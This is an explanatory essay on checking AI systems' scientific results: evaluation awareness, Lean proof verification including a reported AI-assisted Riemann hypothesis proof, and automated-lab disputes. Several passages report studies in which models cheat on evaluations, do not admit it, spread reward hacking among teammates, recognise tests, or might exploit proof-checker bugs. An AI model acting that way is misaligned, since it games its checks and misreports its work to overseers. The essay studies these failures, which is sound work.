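The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order at the top of the table is uncertain, but chance can't explain the difference between the top and the bottom.

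Cheating can greatly inflate test scores. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks. They passed 41.5% on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model the institute tested for cheating attempted it. The models did not consistently admit this when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

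A cheating rate is itself a test result, so it too depends on the fifth condition. Gray Swan's scenarios are private, which keeps them out of training data but doesn't stop an agent from recognising one as artificial. A low rate may mean that an agent seldom cheats in general, or only that it seldom cheats when there are signs of a test. An agent might also cheat more in a simulation than in real work, because nothing real is at stake. The 0.8% is good evidence about behaviour in scenarios like Gray Swan's, but weaker evidence about behaviour in a laboratory's own project.

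### Is this only another new condition?

A sceptic could call the fifth condition unnecessary. Any device may fail in conditions where nobody has measured its errors, and being outside a test is another such condition, like murky water for the fish classifier. The arithmetic supports this objection, since "recognised tests" and "everything else" are just two kinds of cases with different weights in testing and in use.

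The ecologist can fix a lack of murky-water photographs in her test set by taking some and adding them. But if every case she adds looks like a test, the set will still lack cases that don't, however many she adds.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When the shared record of teammates' work was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated. A test of single agents would miss this, but it is an ordinary failure under new conditions, not a response to being tested, and Vaid found it by testing agents in teams.

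The sceptic is right about some systems. Suppose experts photographed every test fish on a measuring board, and the classifier does better when the board is in the picture. The classifier fails the fifth condition, but the ecologist can take the board away and test it again. The inputs to specialised predictors contain few such clues. AlphaFold gets a sequence of letters, and the sequence of a test protein looks much like any other. With a language model or an agent, clues can come from the wording, the files or the neatness of the task, and the others remain when one is removed.

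More varied training may not remove the problem either. A classifier that relies on gravel will start making mistakes when its developers add photographs from other lakes, and training can then correct it. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward gets high scores in every new training environment, so its scores don't reveal the problem.

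### Tests drawn from real use

The ecologist avoided this problem when she used a random sample of her photographs to correct the share of trout. If the model labels every photograph before she draws the sample, it can't treat the sampled photographs differently. Then r equals f in the formula, and the gap is zero however sensitive the model is to tests.

This works only where someone can find out the right answer for real cases. It also comes too late when an agent has already deleted a file, and a developer can't use it to decide whether to release a model.

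In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed building tests from real past conversations by removing the last response and having the new model write a replacement. Li and colleagues checked whether this makes conversations from different models indistinguishable. Even after they replaced the last nine messages, the judges' scores depended on which company's model had taken part in the original conversation. Such tests are closer to real use than invented ones, but researchers still have to check the blinding, as Teira says of experiments on people.

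### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal activity, to separate test prompts from real ones. The best probe for each of the six open models had an AUC above 0.7. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training-task attempts it sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

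A good enough probe would let people separate the tests that the system recognises as tests from those it doesn't. In the thought experiment, the system recognises 900 of 1,000 tests and makes 9 errors on them, but makes 20 errors on the other 100. Someone who could pick out those 100 would find the 20% error rate from laboratory tests alone. But if the probe sorted 10% of each group wrongly, the "unrecognised" group would contain 180 tests with about 19 errors, and the estimated error rate would be only 10.5%.

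Researchers can also measure the effect of recognising a test directly, by weakening the model's internal signal for "test", running the same tests again and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which changing such signals altered safety-relevant behaviour. This method requires access to the model's weights, which outside scientists don't have for the leading commercial models. Weakening a signal may also disturb other parts of the network, so a careful experimenter would weaken an unrelated signal by the same amount for comparison. And because people can still trace only part of what happens inside a large network, finding no signal would not prove that the model treats tests and real use alike.

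## Results that can be checked without trusting the system

A scientist who can't tell whether an AI system behaves the same outside tests can sometimes check its result instead. Suppose a language model gives 89 and 97 as the factors of 8,633. Finding the factors takes some searching, but anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying them. This check works whether the model calculated the answer, copied it or guessed, and however often it is wrong about other numbers.

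### Finding a candidate and justifying a claim

In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which they show that it deserves belief. Duede, who argued in 2022 that trust in a trained network needs a new kind of justification, uses this distinction to argue that a network's opacity matters when scientists present its output as a finding, but does no harm when they only use the output to decide what to investigate and then justify the finding in some other way. He gives two cases.

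In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues looked for a connection between two kinds of knot invariants. A knot is a closed loop in space, and an invariant is a property that stays the same when the loop is moved or deformed without being cut. Some invariants describe a knot's geometry, while others are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometric invariants, and it was right about 78% of the time, which suggested a connection. They then measured how much each input affected the network's error, and three inputs stood out. Mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured how it is related to the signature. After constructing counterexamples to their first version, they revised the conjecture and proved it, and readers can check the proof without trusting the network.

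In the other case, Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a network in 2018 to forecast where aftershocks would occur. It reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. When the researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities, they found that three quantities seismologists had not considered relevant, including the maximum change in shear stress, explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts. In Duede's view, the revised theory is justified by its physics and its own predictions.

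The justification is weaker here than for the knots, because nobody can prove a theory of earthquakes and people have to test it on earthquakes instead. If they use the same records that trained the network, a flaw in those records could cause errors in both the network and the test. A check is independent of a source only if whatever causes an error in the source does not also cause the check to miss it.

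### What a proof checker does

Mathematicians can get very close to a fully independent check. Lean, which Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates to 2013, is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its central part, the kernel, is a small program that compares every step of a proof with a fixed set of rules. Here is how such a check works for 2 + 2 = 4. Write S(n) for the number after n, so that 3 is S(2) and 4 is S(3), and take two rules for addition:

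x + 0 = x

x + S(y) = S(x + y)

The proof is then:

2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = S(3) = 4

Each equals sign follows from one of the rules or from the definition of a number. If someone wrote 5 at the end, the kernel would reject the proof, because neither would justify that step. The same check applies to a student's proof and an AI system's proof, because the kernel uses no information about who chose the steps or why.

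On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum has a finite value for complex numbers s with a real part above 1, and mathematicians have a standard way of extending the function to every other number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from the expected number. He also notes that Alpöge published no paper, only the Lean code and a four-page note.

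The code has about 17 million lines. Someone who read a line per second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to get through it, and would probably understand little of it. Nobody has to do this, because the kernel checks every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports four checks that he ran on computers at the University of Waterloo:

1. He compiled all 175,187 files.
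2. He listed the axioms on which the theorems depend.
3. He ran every file through Lean's kernel again.
4. He had a second kernel, which other people had written independently, check the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results that the theorems use.

All four checks finished without errors. The list of axioms matters because Lean allows authors to assume statements without proof. Anyone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by assuming it, but the assumption would appear in the list. Rubinstein found only Lean's three standard axioms.

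### What people still have to trust

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to decide whether it is the statement they had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3: aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice the mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone had typed n = 0 instead of n ≥ 3, the statement would reduce to 1 + 1 ≠ 1, and the kernel would accept a very short proof of it.

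For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement is short and experts had examined it beforehand. It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, and amounts to this:

if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

The project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) produced this formal statement more than a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have worded the statement to suit Alpöge's argument. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two separate tools confirmed that his code proves exactly this statement.

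Other statements are much harder to check. Xena reports that a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math formalised in October, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

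The kernel is software too, and can have bugs. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very good at finding them. In August he had to publish two reports on bugs that could have let a false proof through. An AI system told to produce a proof might exploit such a bug, although Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has only seen this when someone asked for it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive and recommends the strictest checks for them.

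The main precaution is to use several kernels, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Hacking made the same argument about microscopes. One of the newer kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. Compiler bugs could still undermine that guarantee, so Breitner also produced a version in another programming language.

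The checks are not fully independent. Claude wrote con-leche, under Breitner's supervision, because the official kernel had bugs, and that same kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. But several other kernels, written by different people in different languages, also accepted Alpöge's proof. For the result to be wrong, all of them would have to make compatible mistakes on the same steps. That is far less likely than an error in a long proof that only a few referees have read.

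### Three manuscripts with a sign error

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

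About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not, so a reader had to notice the wrong sign that Lean's kernel would have rejected. The repository's description warned that some of the results without Lean code "could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). Only three of the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code were withdrawn, but that count includes only the errors that people found and could not repair within a day. To rely on one of the others, a reader has to either know how often the model is wrong or read the proof.

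Lean code doesn't guarantee a result by itself either. Xena counted about 38 of 290 theorems for which the accompanying code doesn't even state the main result. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw the words "with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

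### Checks that sometimes pass a false result

A proof assistant's kernel can't check claims about enzymes or minerals, so people have to test them with experiments, which sometimes give positive results for false claims. How strongly a positive result supports a claim therefore depends on the source of the candidate claims.

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 compounds, of which 1% really block the enzyme. The laboratory's test detects 90% of the compounds that work and also passes 5% of those that don't:

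| | Compounds | Pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 100 | 90 |
| Do not work | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

Only 90 of the 585 compounds that pass, or 15%, actually work, even though the test is right about 95% of all the compounds. In general, if π is the share of candidates that are true, s the share of true ones that pass and f the share of false ones that pass:

share of passing candidates that are true = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

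When f is 0, the formula gives 100% for any π above 0, and the quality of the source drops out. This table shows how quickly it comes back, with s at 90% throughout:

| False candidates that pass | 1% of candidates true | 10% true | 50% true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 67% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The team can test the 585 compounds again by a different method. If the second test has the same error rates as the first but its errors are independent, it passes 81 working compounds and about 25 that don't work, which raises the share that work from 15% to 77%. If the same impurity misleads both tests, so that they make the same mistakes, the share stays at 15%.

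### The A-Lab dispute

Researchers who automate the test as well as the search may not know f at all. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) described the A-Lab in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. In this lab, robots make inorganic powders, and machine-learning software helps plan the experiments and interpret the results. They reported that in 17 days the lab made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets, which came from a database of compounds that calculations predict to be stable.

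The laboratory uses X-ray diffraction to see what a powder contains. The angles at which X-rays scatter most strongly depend on how the atoms are arranged. A predicted compound might have two metals in an ordered arrangement on separate sites, while in the real powder the metals may be mixed at random over the same sites. The two versions can have very similar diffraction patterns, except that the ordered one produces extra lines. Software that looks for the predicted compound can therefore find a good match in a powder that contains the disordered one.

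*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leeman and colleagues later re-examined the A-Lab's diffraction data and concluded that none of the compounds were new. About two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and other scientists had already reported most of the rest.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues' *Author Correction* removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake, which left 40 successes out of 57 targets. They then analysed the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the successes and found the other four inconclusive. They also explained that "new" had meant new to their prediction platform and not necessarily to science.

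Szymanski and colleagues arrived at 36 and Leeman and colleagues at 0 because they counted different things. Szymanski and colleagues counted a partly disordered version of a target as a success, whereas Leeman and colleagues regarded it as a different material. The critics have the better case on whether the laboratory had discovered new materials, the question most readers cared about, and Szymanski and colleagues largely concede this in their correction. The automated analysis was fairly good at the narrower task of checking whether a product matched its target, with 36 of 40 results confirmed. But a match could not show that the material was new. To establish that, people had to compare ordered with disordered models and search the older literature.

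Di Gianluca and colleagues did both in a test of their own. They took 34 compounds that three large databases list as stable or nearly stable, and tried to make each by melting the ingredients together in an electric arc:

| What formed | Targets |
|---|---|
| A structure that at least one database predicts to be stable | 6 |
| Another structure with the same composition | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
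| Another solid solution | 1 |
| A mixture of other substances | 11 |
| Something they could not identify | 4 |

Software that couldn't tell ordered from disordered structures would have reported up to 16 successes here instead of six. Only three of the six were clearly new compounds. Two were already in the literature, and the sixth had a structure type already known from the same three elements in other proportions. The researchers had screened out known compounds when they chose their targets, but the databases were incomplete. One database listed a compound as "theoretical" although it had an entry in a collection of known crystals.

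Three out of 34 is about 9%, but this is not a general value for π. Some of the other 31 compounds may form by a different method, and the success rate also depends heavily on which candidates are chosen. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds within a well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of 15.

### More ideas than tests

AI systems can lower π by making it easy to propose candidates. Suppose the agent now lists 100,000 compounds, and the extra 90,000 contain only 100 more that work. The same test passes 180 working compounds and 4,990 that don't work. The team finds twice as many working compounds as before, but it has to retest nearly 29 compounds for each one, up from 6.5.

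In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, about 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Google DeepMind also says the gap between ideas and tests is widening in most disciplines, though not in mathematics or computer science. Automated laboratories could help, but they are expensive, suit only some fields, and can't make cells grow faster.

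Google's own examples show why the system's hypotheses need testing. The microbiologist José Penadés had spent most of a decade studying how certain superbugs acquire the means to spread between species. Within two days, Google's Co-Scientist produced five explanations and ranked his unpublished answer first. Penadés could recognise it as correct because his laboratory had already done the experiments, whereas anyone else would have had five plausible hypotheses to test.

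Gary Peltz of Stanford chose two existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. This is good evidence for those two drugs, whoever suggested them, but weak evidence that Co-Scientist chooses better than Peltz, because a random split of the five drugs into groups of three and two would put both working drugs in the larger group 30% of the time.

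### Proofs that nobody understands

Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expects mathematics to suffer from "proof indigestion", in which AI systems produce breakthroughs faster than people can review them. He proposes making automatic verification standard, combining formal languages such as Lean with checks of reasoning in ordinary language. Such verification is enough for someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true. For example, mathematicians have proved many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis holds, then …". A verified proof of the hypothesis would establish all of these without the "if", whether or not anyone understood why it was true.

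But mathematicians also read proofs to learn methods they can use on other problems, and a kernel's verdict contains no methods. The Riemann proof still had no complete human explanation five days after its release, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026). Rubinstein had begun to write one with the help of three AI systems. His 265-page draft of 22 November derives the hypothesis from an inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove outright. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted two rewritten versions of the Lean proof, one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of 300,000. Mathematicians may therefore just come to understand a proof later than they become certain of it, though nobody can promise that this will happen for every proof.

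*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage. The unchecked definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups show one way this could happen. If later proofs build on a definition that is subtly wrong, every kernel will accept them, and only someone who understands the subject can find the fault.
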